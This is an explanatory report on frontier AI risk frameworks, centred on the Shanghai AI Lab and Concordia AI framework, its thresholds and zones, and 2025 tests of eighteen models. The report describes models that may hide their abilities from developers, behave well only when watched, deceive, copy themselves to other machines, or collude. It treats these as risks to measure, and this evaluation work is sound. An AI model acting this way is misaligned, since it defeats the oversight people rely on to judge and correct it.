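# Frontier AI risk frameworks developed with external research partners: what they assess, how they are revised, and how they compare with developers' own policies

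## What a frontier AI risk framework is and who writes one

A frontier AI risk framework is a written procedure for deciding when an AI model is too dangerous to release, or to develop further, without stronger protection. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A framework lists the severe harms to look for, the test results that count as too dangerous, and the steps that must follow. Most frameworks are developer policies, which AI companies write for their own models and apply themselves. An institute framework comes from a research institute or nonprofit, alone or with partners, and its writers usually have no say over the models it covers.

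The bar for a "severe" risk is high. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), it considered frameworks most useful for risks with four features: the model adds danger beyond what a search engine does, the harm could be very large, there is a credible path to it, and it could happen too fast or be too hard to reverse for repairs afterwards to work. To indicate scale, the Forum cited the British government's register of national risks, which defines a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage.

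### The basic rule and the usual steps

The core rule of a framework is that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before going further. For example, if a model can guide a novice through producing a known pathogen, the developer might have to secure the model's files and filter its answers on biology. The rule is conditional because developers cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do. Anthropic, explaining its policy around the time of the 2023 British AI safety summit, compared the situation to a car industry in which any new model might sprout a rocket booster. Part of the Forum's case for the rule is that tying safeguards to test results also spares developers the expense of adding them years before they are needed.

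*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into six stages, and most frameworks contain some version of them. Risk identification means working out how a model could contribute to a severe harm. Setting thresholds means deciding how much risk is too much. Risk analysis is largely testing, and risk evaluation compares the results with the thresholds. Mitigation covers any measure that lowers the risk, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its users, limiting access, or protecting its weights. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model outside the developer's control.) Governance covers who makes decisions, what the developer publishes and when the framework is reviewed.

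Company policies vary in which of these steps they include. The nonprofit METR, which studies advanced AI agents, compared twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve described safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability. Nine defined levels of dangerous capability, nine gave conditions for halting a deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven committed to testing that brings out a model's full abilities. That gap may matter more than it seems to, because the policies' if-then rules depend on testing to detect dangerous abilities, and a weak test can miss one that a determined attacker would later find.

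The dangers METR found most often were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Some companies also covered mass persuasion, or models that copy themselves to other servers.

### How a test result comes to stand for a risk

Frameworks use separate kinds of threshold for harm, which is what people care about, and for ability, which is what tests measure. A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, in likelihood and severity, that is not to be exceeded. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers a stated response. Both are, or should be, based on a risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk that someone has decided to accept. An invented example, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, shows how the three connect.

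Suppose a government's risk tolerance, the total risk it will accept from all AI models together, is a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a poison attack that kills a thousand people. If ten comparable models are on the market and the government divides this risk equally among them, the risk threshold for each model is an added chance of 1 in 10,000 per year. No laboratory can test a model against this threshold directly, because measuring such a low rate would take thousands of years of observation.

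The government's analysts therefore work backwards from the limit. They estimate that 200 people a year seriously attempt such an attack and that each, using textbooks and a search engine, has a one-in-a-million chance of success. Without the model, the yearly risk is about 200 × 1/1,000,000, or 2 in 10,000. A model that raises each attacker's chance by half, to 1.5 in a million, adds 200 × 0.5/1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is exactly the limit.

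A model's uplift is how much it improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available tools. The analysts can approximate it with an experiment. They choose a harmless laboratory task that they believe is about as hard as the real one and give it to two groups of volunteers, only one of which can use the model. The model reaches the capability threshold if one and a half times as many novices finish the task with it as without it, for example 30 percent instead of 20 percent. This threshold stands in for a risk threshold that nobody could measure.

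Every step from the test result to the added risk is an estimate. If 400 people a year make the attempt instead of 200, the same model with the same test result adds twice the risk. The volunteers' task may also be a poor substitute for the real one.

The same calculation can include safeguards. A stronger model that triples each attacker's chance of success would add 4 in 10,000, four times the limit. If its safeguards keep nine in ten attackers from getting any help, the added risk falls to 0.4 in 10,000, which is within the limit, even though the model's underlying ability is unchanged. Developers therefore check both whether a model has a dangerous ability at all and whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, as the Frontier Model Forum describes. Few developers write out a calculation like this. The Forum says that risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative,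 and that where figures exist they often come from expert judgement, because there is no record of past accidents to count.

The phrase "other available tools" also doesn't specify a baseline. A developer can measure uplift against a fixed point, such as the tools of 2023, or against whatever is on the market on the day of release. With a fixed baseline, a careful company may hold back while less careful ones go ahead. A moving baseline can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep". In the invented example, a model that improved an attacker's chance of success by only a fifth over the previous model would pass, but five such releases in a row would multiply the original chance by about two and a half.

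Uplift assumes a human attacker. Some frameworks also cover loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. For that risk, a model's propensity (what it tends to do) matters as well as its capability (what it is able to do). A model might be able to copy itself to an outside server but never try. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, requires companies to define their risk levels by capability and allows them to add propensity. Propensity is harder to test than capability because a model could behave well only when it detects that someone is watching.

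### From a proposal in 2023 to a legal duty

METR developed the idea in 2023, when it was a team within the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each developer state what level of AI capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improved. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and presented the policies as a first step that willing companies could take by themselves.

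METR's text is dated 26 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) had published the first company policy a week earlier, crediting the Alignment Research Center with the idea. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework by the end of the year, and Google DeepMind had a policy by May 2024.

Governments and companies met at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more signed later. The signatories agreed to evaluate their models for severe risks, put the necessary mitigations in place and publish a framework for doing so. Only three of the original sixteen already had a detailed policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), the first edition of its comparison of these policies.

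By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six that had not, including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on users' devices. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report (2025).

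Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has published a policy than whether it follows that policy. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, rated Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, but it based that rating on the company's own survey answers. It could not tell how closely Google DeepMind and Meta followed their frameworks.

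In late 2026 the total is at least thirteen developers if Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, is included. Zhipu wrote the framework of Tse and colleagues with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation. The framework covers open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A stricter count would exclude Zhipu because the framework addresses developers of these models in general.

The count means somewhat less now that publication is no longer purely voluntary. Since 1 January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish a framework, as Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains. The law also requires them to follow what they publish. Legislators borrowed much of this from the companies. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS compared American state bills up to June 2026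 and found that the stricter ones had stalled, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Under SB 53, companies still choose their own thresholds and can revise them. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy from February 2026 onwards, numbered 3.0 to 3.4.

### Three roles for outside researchers

Some outside researchers write their own frameworks. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published one in July 2025, with red lines for intolerable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings. By November 2026 it had reached version 2.0. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on risk management, has written another. Outside researchers can set thresholds where they think the evidence points, without considering the effect on a product of their own. However, they cannot enforce a red line that requires development to stop, because only the developer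 can stop it.

Others advise a company on its policy. METR did so in 2023 and still publishes sample drafts and offers help to companies writing their own. This advice can change what happens to a real model, but the company decides the final text. The framework by Tse and colleagues falls somewhere between writing and advising, with five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Z.AI.

The remaining role is to test models and grade policies. METR has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute rate how well AI companies manage risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who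 decides. Graders can work from published text alone, without the access that testers often need and companies can refuse, but this makes them better placed to judge a company's promises than its conduct.

### The four organisations

The four organisations whose work matters most here differ in how close they are to the AI industry and to government, but none is a conventional AI company.

Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, lists Shanghai AI Laboratory among China's state-backed labs. The laboratory writes rules for AI developers and is also a developer itself, training the Intern series of models.

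Concordia AI, its partner, is a social enterprise that advises on AI safety in China and promotes international cooperation. In a 2024 report, it described itself as independent of any government or political group and not funded by one. It also disclosed that it had received consulting fees from unnamed companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It stated that the fees had no connection with that report, but they are relevant wherever Concordia AI scores individual companies' models.

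SaferAI was founded in 2023. Besides rating companies, it tries to quantify AI risk, especially in cyberattacks, and it helped draft the European code of practice. Its money comes from several institutional and private funders in AI safety, according to its page on Manifund, a site for charitable grants, but it does not publish the full list.

METR gets its funding from foundation and individual donations and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the frontier developers, but it relies on large amounts of free model access from the companies for its evaluations and research.

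## The framework of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI: structure and thresholds

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (the Shanghai framework) around the World AI Conference in Shanghai in late July 2025. It is a guideline for developers of general-purpose AI models. The two organisations wrote it together, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), an issue of its newsletter. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, announced it as part of SafeWork, a group of safety projects that also includes a reasoning model from the laboratory. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the framework to existing models. Concordia AI's technical staff also contributed to that report, although its requested citation names only the laboratory.

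Chinese companies had already made safety promises, mostly in general terms. By the time of the conference, 22 of them had signed a domestic set of voluntary commitments, whose organisers had just added a pledge to prevent risks "in frontier fields". Concordia AI pointed out that the new text did not define those risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted at the time that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. The Shanghai framework is more specific, since it names the dangers to test for and sets a response for each level of risk. But no company is required to use it, including those that signed the domestic commitments.

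The framework has the same six stages, from risk identification to governance, as Tse and colleagues' companion framework for open-weight models. They roughly follow the usual order of risk management outside AI, and the companion cites IEC/ISO 31010, an international standard on risk assessment methods. General standards can organise the work, but a developer can't use them to decide how much help with hacking is too much. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI-specific standards are also of limited use, because most predate frontier AI and were meant for narrower systems.

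Shanghai AI Lab cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR for the concept of frontier risk, and Concordia AI describes the framework as similar to frontier safety frameworks elsewhere. The framework is more distinctive in its risk zones and its method of threat analysis.

### Four domains, each with its own source of threat

Risk identification starts by sorting severe risks into four domains by the source of the threat. The laboratory's web page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, defines them as follows.

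Misuse risks come from outsiders who deliberately use a model to do harm. Loss-of-control risks come from a model's own propensity to undermine human control. Accident risks come from operator error or from a model's misjudgement, especially in critical infrastructure, where one failure can set off others. Systemic risks come from a mismatch between the technology and the institutions around it, and can arise from wide use of AI even if no single model is especially dangerous.

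Sorting by source is useful because the same safeguard does not work against every source. Checking customers' identities may keep a criminal away from a model, but it does nothing about a model that hides its abilities from its developer. However, the scheme fits loss of control less well than it fits misuse. The laboratory includes both active loss of control, in which an AI system works against its overseers, and passive loss of control, in which human oversight gradually decreases. In the passive case, people could hand over more and more decisions to a perfectly obedient system that has no propensity to undermine control. The source would then be closer to the one the laboratory assigns to systemic risk.

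Shanghai AI Lab tests seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research and development, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. Of the framework's four domains, the accident domain is not tested, and collusion is the only area tested in the systemic domain. The laboratory gives collusion no risk zone, on the grounds that it cannot be assessed by relating a model's capability to risk alone. In practice, the thresholds therefore apply to misuse and loss of control.

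Tse and colleagues later added detail to the accident domain, at least for open-weight models. A company that trains a downloaded model further on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken its safety training. If many products depend on the same base model, a flaw in that model appears in all of them, but a correction reaches only the companies that install it.

### E-T-C analysis, with a worked example

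The framework gets from a domain to a threshold using E-T-C analysis, which describes a threat by its deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. Tse and colleagues define all three in their companion to version 2.0.

The deployment environment (E) is the setting in which a model operates, including who uses it, for what, under which rules, and with what oversight. The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever could trigger the harm, such as a criminal, a tired operator or the model itself. The enabling capability (C) is what the model must be able to do for the harm to occur, assuming no extra safeguards. Analysts focus most on bottleneck capabilities, which most directly determine whether the harm is possible.

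A hypothetical cyberattack shows how these fit together. Suppose the outcome to prevent is an attack that cuts off a city's electricity for several days. The environment is a coding agent that can run commands, access the internet, and be used by anyone with a credit card. The threat source is a group of criminals who are capable programmers and know how to get around a model's refusals, but have never attacked industrial equipment.

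To find the bottleneck, an analyst divides the attack into four steps and estimates the group's chance of completing each one without AI:

- getting into the electricity company's office network: 50 percent
- moving from there to the network that controls the equipment: 40 percent
- writing a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) for the control software: 1 percent
- keeping the power off once inside: 50 percent

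If each figure is the chance of completing a step after the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of the whole attack is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 1,000. A model that made the first step certain would only double that, to 1 in 500. A model that raised the third step from 1 percent to 50 percent would multiply it by fifty, to 1 in 20. The third step, writing the exploit, is therefore the bottleneck, and a test should measure a model's ability to do it.

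In this case, a model crosses the red line if it makes a days-long blackout of a city a realistic prospect for such a group. The yellow line is a sign that a model is approaching that point. For example, the model might write working exploits for 2 out of 20 known flaws in control software while working alone in an isolated test network. If that 10 percent success rate carried over to the real attack, the group's chance of success would be 1 in 100. That is ten times the original figure but still well below 1 in 20, so the developer would have some time to react.

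The environment and the source can change the answer even if the model stays the same. If the developer checks who its customers are and blocks the group, the chance falls back to 1 in 1,000. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights, those checks disappear. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of people who could then use the model: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a developer's own. The last two can remove the safeguards and republish the altered model for ordinary users to download. Tse and colleagues therefore want an open-weight model to count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They also want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could make it do with further training, which may be much more than it can do at release.

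### What the lines are, and how much of them a test can measure

Shanghai AI Lab describes red lines as both intolerable thresholds and unacceptable outcomes. It describes yellow lines as both early warning indicators and concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to those outcomes. The difference between an indicator and a scenario matters because a tester can observe an indicator, such as a score, while a scenario also involves an attacker and a setting, neither of which is present when a model answers test questions.

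Tse and colleagues note that version 2.0 sets separate red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. However, the tests can establish only part of what each red line covers. In the table below, the middle column is based on Shanghai AI Lab's descriptions of its tests under version 1.0, and the right-hand column lists what an evaluator would still have to decide.

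| Area | What a tester can observe | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Servers entered, hidden text found, working exploits written | Whether the skill would carry over to a well-defended network |
| Biological and chemical risks | Mistakes spotted in laboratory procedures; hazardous questions answered or refused | Whether this would get someone past the hardest steps in making a weapon |
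| Persuasion and manipulation | Change in a person's or another model's opinion after a dialogue | Whether the influence was unfair or against the target's interests |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Contradictory statements under pressure; unexpectedly poor test results | What the model believed, and whether it intended to mislead |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Work that departs from the assigned objective | Whether the model is secretly pursuing another one |
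| Self-replication | A complete, working copy on another machine | Whether the copy could survive attempts to remove it |
| Collusion | Money or information that a group of agents obtains by fraud | How the same agents would fare against real institutions |

Self-replication comes closest to a line that a tester can simply check. The model either produces a working copy of itself or doesn't, and the event in the test is nearly the event that people worry about. (It still takes judgement to say how much harm a copy would do.)

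Shanghai AI Lab is most concerned about influence that is hidden or unfair, often against the target's interests. But it treats a significant shift in opinion, which is easy to measure, as a sign of successful persuasion and manipulation. A model that used good evidence to talk someone out of a false belief would also produce such a shift. The laboratory put most models in the yellow zone for this area, which shows that they were persuasive but is weaker evidence that they were manipulative.

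The laboratory defines dishonesty as a statement that contradicts the model's own beliefs and is intended to make a person accept it as true. This makes deception hard to test for, because a tester can see the statement but has to infer the belief and the intention.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers compare models with the yellow lines throughout development, with one analysis before training, another before release, and continuous monitoring afterwards to inform work on the next generation of models. Before training, when there are no capabilities to measure yet, a developer can forecast the gap between the model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this gap widens as models get larger, so the choice of model size also affects risk.

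### Risk zones and what each requires

In the evaluation stage, the developer places a model in a green, yellow or red zone for each area of risk, so a model can be green for cyber offence and yellow for persuasion. The zones determine what the developer should do next. Tse and colleagues had to change these actions for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

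| Zone | Action under version 1.0 | Action for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release of the weights, with documentation and monitoring through available feedback channels |
| Yellow | Stronger mitigations and controlled deployment | Staged release, access for vetted researchers, or use through the developer's servers while it considers releasing the weights |
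| Red | Suspension of development, deployment or both until mitigations are adequate | Suspension or postponement of release until a new evaluation |

The conditions for the green zone are stricter for open-weight models than the table shows. The risk has to be broadly acceptable both for the released model and for versions altered to remove its safeguards.

Most practical mitigation takes place in the yellow zone. Tse and colleagues describe the main tools in version 2.0 as checks on users' identities, limits on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy it. All of these depend on the developer controlling access. Tse and colleagues cite the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 as an example of a workable alternative. Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after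 finishing its safety evaluations. The example shows that a staged release is feasible, but it is not independent evidence that this one was safe, because Z.AI co-wrote the framework that cites it as good practice.

Shanghai AI Lab's account of the red zone refers to suspending "development and/or deployment", so a company could suspend only deployment and go on training the model and using it internally. Suspending deployment may be enough if the danger is an outside attacker. It is much less reassuring if the danger is loss of control, since a model that could copy itself to other machines might do so from inside the company. A red line for loss of control would arguably need to stop development as well, or at least restrict internal use.

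### The AI-45° Law

The zones are based on the "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety should advance in proportion to capability. The name refers to a graph of safety against capability, on which a 45-degree line rises by one unit of safety for every unit of capability. Zhou presented the idea at the World AI Conference in 2024, a year before the framework appeared, and suggested setting yellow and red lines in the same proposal, according to Concordia AI. At the 2025 conference he added a scale of five levels of AI with matching safety standards. A level 4 system, for instance, would exceed 99 percent of human experts in many fields and would need what Zhou called "evolutionary reflective capabilities" to be safe.

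The idea has some official support. At the 2025 conference, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at China's main economic planning agency, singled it out as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety.

As a principle, the law rules out both postponing safety until capabilities are finished and stopping capabilities until safety is finished. It is less helpful for choosing a threshold. Nobody has a common unit for safety and capability, so an angle of 45 degrees has no definite meaning. Stretching the vertical axis would change the slope without making any model safer.

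The law also concerns the pace at which capability and safety improve, whereas the red and yellow lines mark levels. A developer could double both its capability score and its safety score, stay on the 45-degree line, and still build a model that crosses a red line. A developer with weak models could neglect safety research entirely and remain in the green zone. The law therefore adds a reason to watch trends as well as individual results. On that reading, Shanghai AI Lab's observation that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually declined in newer models is a warning, even though no model in the report crossed a red line.

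### Governance and review

The governance part of version 2.0 concentrates on the developer's own risk committees, review boards and internal lines of accountability, according to Tse and colleagues. They consider such bodies necessary but insufficient for open-weight models, because a company's committee has no authority over the people who download and alter its model. They therefore want companies that adapt or host models to set up their own processes. They think it is still unclear who is responsible when somebody alters an open-weight model to do harm.

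For models that reason at length before answering, they also ask developers to disclose whether safety monitoring covers the full chain of reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk the monitoring leaves unaddressed. This matters for the deception tests because a model could plan something harmful in its reasoning and then give a harmless-looking reply.

The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* page recommends re-evaluating models periodically and numbering the versions of each assessment, but does not set an interval. The gaps between revisions have been short so far. Version 1.5, which updated the tests, came out in February 2026, and version 2.0 of the framework followed in July.

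Tse and colleagues are more specific about what should prompt a new test. They say a developer should re-test the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, later-stage training, architecture, tools and ability to act as an agent, or form of release. To guard against risk creep, developers should also check periodically whether a series of small increases in capability has shifted the right threshold. Re-testing after material changes suits AI better than following a fixed schedule, because a model can gain a dangerous ability the day its developer connects it to a new tool, and an annual review might miss this for months. The weakness of this approach is that the developer decides which changes are "material".

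These triggers apply to models. Tse and colleagues promise to update the list of risks in their own framework as new risks emerge. They left out loss of control and systemic risks because they found no substantial evidence that releasing weights worsens either, and they would add them if such evidence appeared.

### Whether the yellow line bridges the gap

A red line that refers to an outcome, such as a days-long blackout, has an advantage over one that refers to a test score, because the outcome remains unacceptable even when tests go out of date. Tests go out of date quickly, since developers may train their models on similar problems, or models may improve until they all get full marks. A red line at 80 percent on some test would then be meaningless.

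No test can show directly that a model has crossed the red line, and a developer can't wait for a blackout to find out. The yellow line is meant to solve this by marking something measurable that comes earlier on the same path. Whether it succeeds depends on which side of the yellow line a model falls.

If a model is clearly below a well-chosen yellow line, a developer can conclude that it adds little risk without knowing exactly how likely the harm is. In the invented case, the attack almost always fails at the exploit step, so a model that can't write an exploit hardly changes the odds of a blackout, however good it is at the other steps.

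This inference depends on how well the test measures the model's abilities. Tse and colleagues warn that ordinary testing, in which an evaluator questions a model and reads its answers, gives only a lower bound on its worst behaviour. Altering the model, for example by training it on harmful material, gives a better idea of what an attacker could get from it. They add that frontier models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use. A developer that relies on ordinary tests might therefore record a model as green when its ability is past the yellow line.

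Once a model has crossed the yellow line, the test is much less informative. Suppose a model in the invented case writes exploits for half of the 20 flaws. On the analyst's estimates, the chance of a successful attack is 1 in 20. But if the electricity company could restore power quickly, so that the chance of keeping it off was 1 percent instead of 50, the same test result would mean a chance of 1 in 1,000. That is no higher than the analyst's original estimate for a group without AI. The two results differ only because of how quickly the company can restore power, which does not depend on the model.

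Even with perfect estimates, someone would still have to decide what probability crosses the red line, such as 1 in 20 or 1 in 200. That number can't be derived from the outcome or the test. It has to come from a risk tolerance, which SaferAI's framework tries to make explicit.

Tse and colleagues keep the judgement and recommend setting thresholds by assessing the environment, source and capability together instead of testing each separately. They add a fourth factor, societal resilience (R), which is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. On their account, a threshold is crossed when the first three factors together exceed what the society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country with well-protected power stations but unacceptable in one without them.

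This probably describes risk more accurately, but it makes the threshold harder to use. Models are available in many countries, and open weights are available in all of them, so a developer would have to choose which country's resilience to consider. Using the least resilient country would be cautious but might block releases that most countries could handle. A holistic assessment is also harder for outsiders to check, because two evaluators can agree on every test result and still put a model in different zones.

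The biological and chemical tests show that the difficulty can begin even before the red line. Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone, and said it would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment to go further. It had scores for what the models knew and how often they refused, but had not established how those scores related to what a person could do with the answers in a laboratory.

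The yellow line thus works reasonably well as a signal to investigate and add safeguards, but less well as a guide to when to stop. E-T-C analysis does not fix how far the red line lies beyond the yellow one, and a new model could cover that distance in a single release. When deciding whether to stop, a developer's risk committee would have to rely on contested estimates and judge a product that its own company wants to sell.

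## Eighteen models tested against the thresholds in July 2025

For its technical report of July 2025 (the 2025 report), Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models from seven developers: six from Alibaba, four from Meta, two each from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and one each from Google and Mistral AI. Thirteen had open weights and ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters (roughly another word for weights). The sizes of the five closed models are unknown. Testing ended on 10 July, and Shanghai AI Lab published the results on 22 July.

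All 18 models are long superseded. The results are a record of mid-2025 and no guide to what current models can do.

The selection had gaps, even for mid-2025. The laboratory mentions that Anthropic had put stronger safeguards on Claude 4 Opus because of its biological abilities, and that OpenAI had rated ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, but it tested neither. It also left out its own Intern models. It therefore avoided grading itself, but the only developer that helped write the framework did not publish its own models' zones.

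Eight of the 18 were reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering. The laboratory tested some of these both with and without reasoning, so most of its tables have 21 rows.

### How scores became zones

For nearly every test, the laboratory converted the result into a safety score between 0 and 1 and set a yellow line, below which a model is in the yellow zone. In many tests the safety score is the failure rate, so a model that solves 25 percent of a set of hacking tasks scores 0.75. A high score can mean either that a model is well guarded or that it lacks the ability to do the tasks, and some of the best scores belong to the weakest models.

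Shanghai AI Lab proposed most of the lines on the basis of the results, and it calls them preliminary references that need proper threat modelling. This is a weakness because researchers who choose the tests, run them and then set the lines know which models will cross them. There is no sign that the laboratory moved a line to get the result it wanted, but the zones deserve less weight than the scores, which anyone can compare with a different line.

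The laboratory reported that no model crossed a red line. However, it says that its methods could not properly assess the red lines in five of the seven areas (cyber offence, persuasion, deception, AI research and self-replication). For most of these, it wants realistic large-scale simulations and a final judgement by human experts. The tests therefore found no sign of a red-line outcome, but they did not measure how close the models were to one.

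### Cyber offence

The laboratory tested how much a model might help a moderately skilled attacker, and how far it could carry out an attack by itself.

For the first, it used CyBench, a set of 40 professional-level competition tasks in which the model has to break into a system and find hidden text. The yellow line was a safety score of 0.6, so a model would cross it by solving more than 40 percent of the tasks. DeepSeek-R1 came closest, solving ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and o4-mini solved nine each. Nearly all the solved tasks had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes or less, although one model solved a task that had taken people 132 minutes.

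Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved 5 percent of the tasks with reasoning off and 17.5 percent with it on, but its scores on written tests of security knowledge hardly changed.

The laboratory built a test, PACEBench, to measure how well models carry out attacks without human help. It has 15 exercises: nine known flaws in real software, three networks that mix weak and sound machines, one attack through several connected machines, and two systems behind firewalls. The yellow line was 50 points out of 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41.7, o4-mini 38.3, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, 13.3. No model completed the attack through connected machines, and none got past the better of the two firewalls.

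On these results, every model was in the green zone for cyber offence, but the margin on PACEBench was small. The connected attack is worth 20 points and scored all or nothing, so a single success there would have raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score to 61.7, well past the threshold.

The test conditions also matter. On CyBench, each model had one run per task and a limit of 30 messages. A real attacker can simply try again. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each task on any one run. It would score about 20 percent in a single run, but over five independent runs it would solve 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, of the tasks at least once. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the true gain would be smaller, but the number of attempts could easily decide which side of a 40 percent line a model falls on. (PACEBench did allow five attempts.)

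The laboratory partly concedes this. It states in its summary that no evaluated model crossed the yellow line, but adds in its discussion of cyber offence that it cannot rule out that frontier models have done so. The two statements are compatible if the first is about the models' scores and the second is about what they could really do. The laboratory also left malware and advanced social engineering (tricking people rather than machines) out of its evaluation because it lacked time and resources.

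### Biological and chemical risks

Concordia AI's staff ran these tests, which had their own three yellow lines. All three lines depended on automated question sets, and nobody measured uplift in people.

One yellow line was for finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Human experts score 38.4 percent on one of the two question sets and 79.0 percent on the other, so their average error rate is 41.3 percent. A model would cross the line by having a lower error rate than that, but no model did. The closest was o4-mini, at about 45 percent.

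Averaging the two sets hides the fact that o4-mini (45.1 percent) and Claude 4 Sonnet (44.6 percent) beat the experts on the harder one. If beating the experts on either set had been enough, those two models would have been yellow. DeepSeek-R1 came within about two points of the experts on the easier set.

The other two lines were for hazardous knowledge, one in biology and one in chemistry, and every model beat the experts on both. On multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the models scored between 71.6 and 87.7 percent, and the experts scored 60.5 percent. On the chemical equivalent, the models scored between 53.2 and 79.4 percent, and the experts scored 43.3 percent. The expert figures are not very reliable, because they come from only two specialists in each subject, working without outside resources.

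Refusal rates varied widely. On one set of dangerous biological requests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning refused 95.6 percent and DeepSeek-V3 refused 12.8 percent. The results were worse for chemistry, where ten of the 21 configurations refused fewer than a tenth of a set of plainly harmful questions.

The laboratory then combined knowledge and refusals in one score. In biology, the score is the average of four percentages: the model's error rates on two knowledge tests and its refusal rates on two refusal tests. The yellow line was 55 percent. Applying the formula to the published scores leaves only two models on the green side, Claude 4 Sonnet and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. Chemistry used a similar formula, with the line at 51.3 percent. Only the small Llama model stays green there, and o4-mini misses by less than half a point.

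An average like this is a poor measure of danger. A model that got every knowledge question wrong and refused nothing would score (100 + 100 + 0 + 0)/4, or 50 percent. A model that got every knowledge question right and refused every request would score (0 + 0 + 100 + 100)/4, also 50 percent, and both would count as yellow. The first model could not give anyone dangerous information, while the second could do so only if somebody got past its refusals, which is a serious worry with open weights and a smaller one with a well-guarded service. A developer would need to handle the two cases differently.

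Most models fell below the threshold in these two tests, but Shanghai AI Lab concluded only that it could not rule out the yellow zone for most of them. This caution is justified because the results could be too high or too low.

Some limitations of the testing would make the models look safer than they are. The laboratory describes its testing as low-elicitation, meaning it made little effort to draw out the models' full abilities. It thinks that with more effort, some models might already have passed the threshold for laboratory procedures. It also had no access to the more hazardous private question sets and did not test models connected to specialised biological software.

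Other errors would make the models look more dangerous than they are. Multiple-choice questions include the right answer among the options, which an attacker would have to work out unaided. The laboratory cites earlier studies in which models that did well on the same kind of questions gave people no significant advantage over an internet search. Concordia AI would have needed stronger elicitation to declare a model green. To declare one yellow with any confidence, it would have needed evidence that good answers help people do harm. It had neither, but the result does support a recommendation to run the more expensive tests.

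### Persuasion and manipulation

This was the only area in which the laboratory experimented on people. Each of the 8,913 participants talked with a model about three topics drawn at random from a list of nine, which included nuclear energy, genetic engineering of unborn babies, and the use of AI in criminal sentencing.

At the start of each conversation, the participant rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 10. The model, posing as a helpful assistant, then had more than five turns to change the participant's view. It argued for the statement if the rating was 5 or lower and against it if the rating was 6 or higher. The participant then rated their agreement again.

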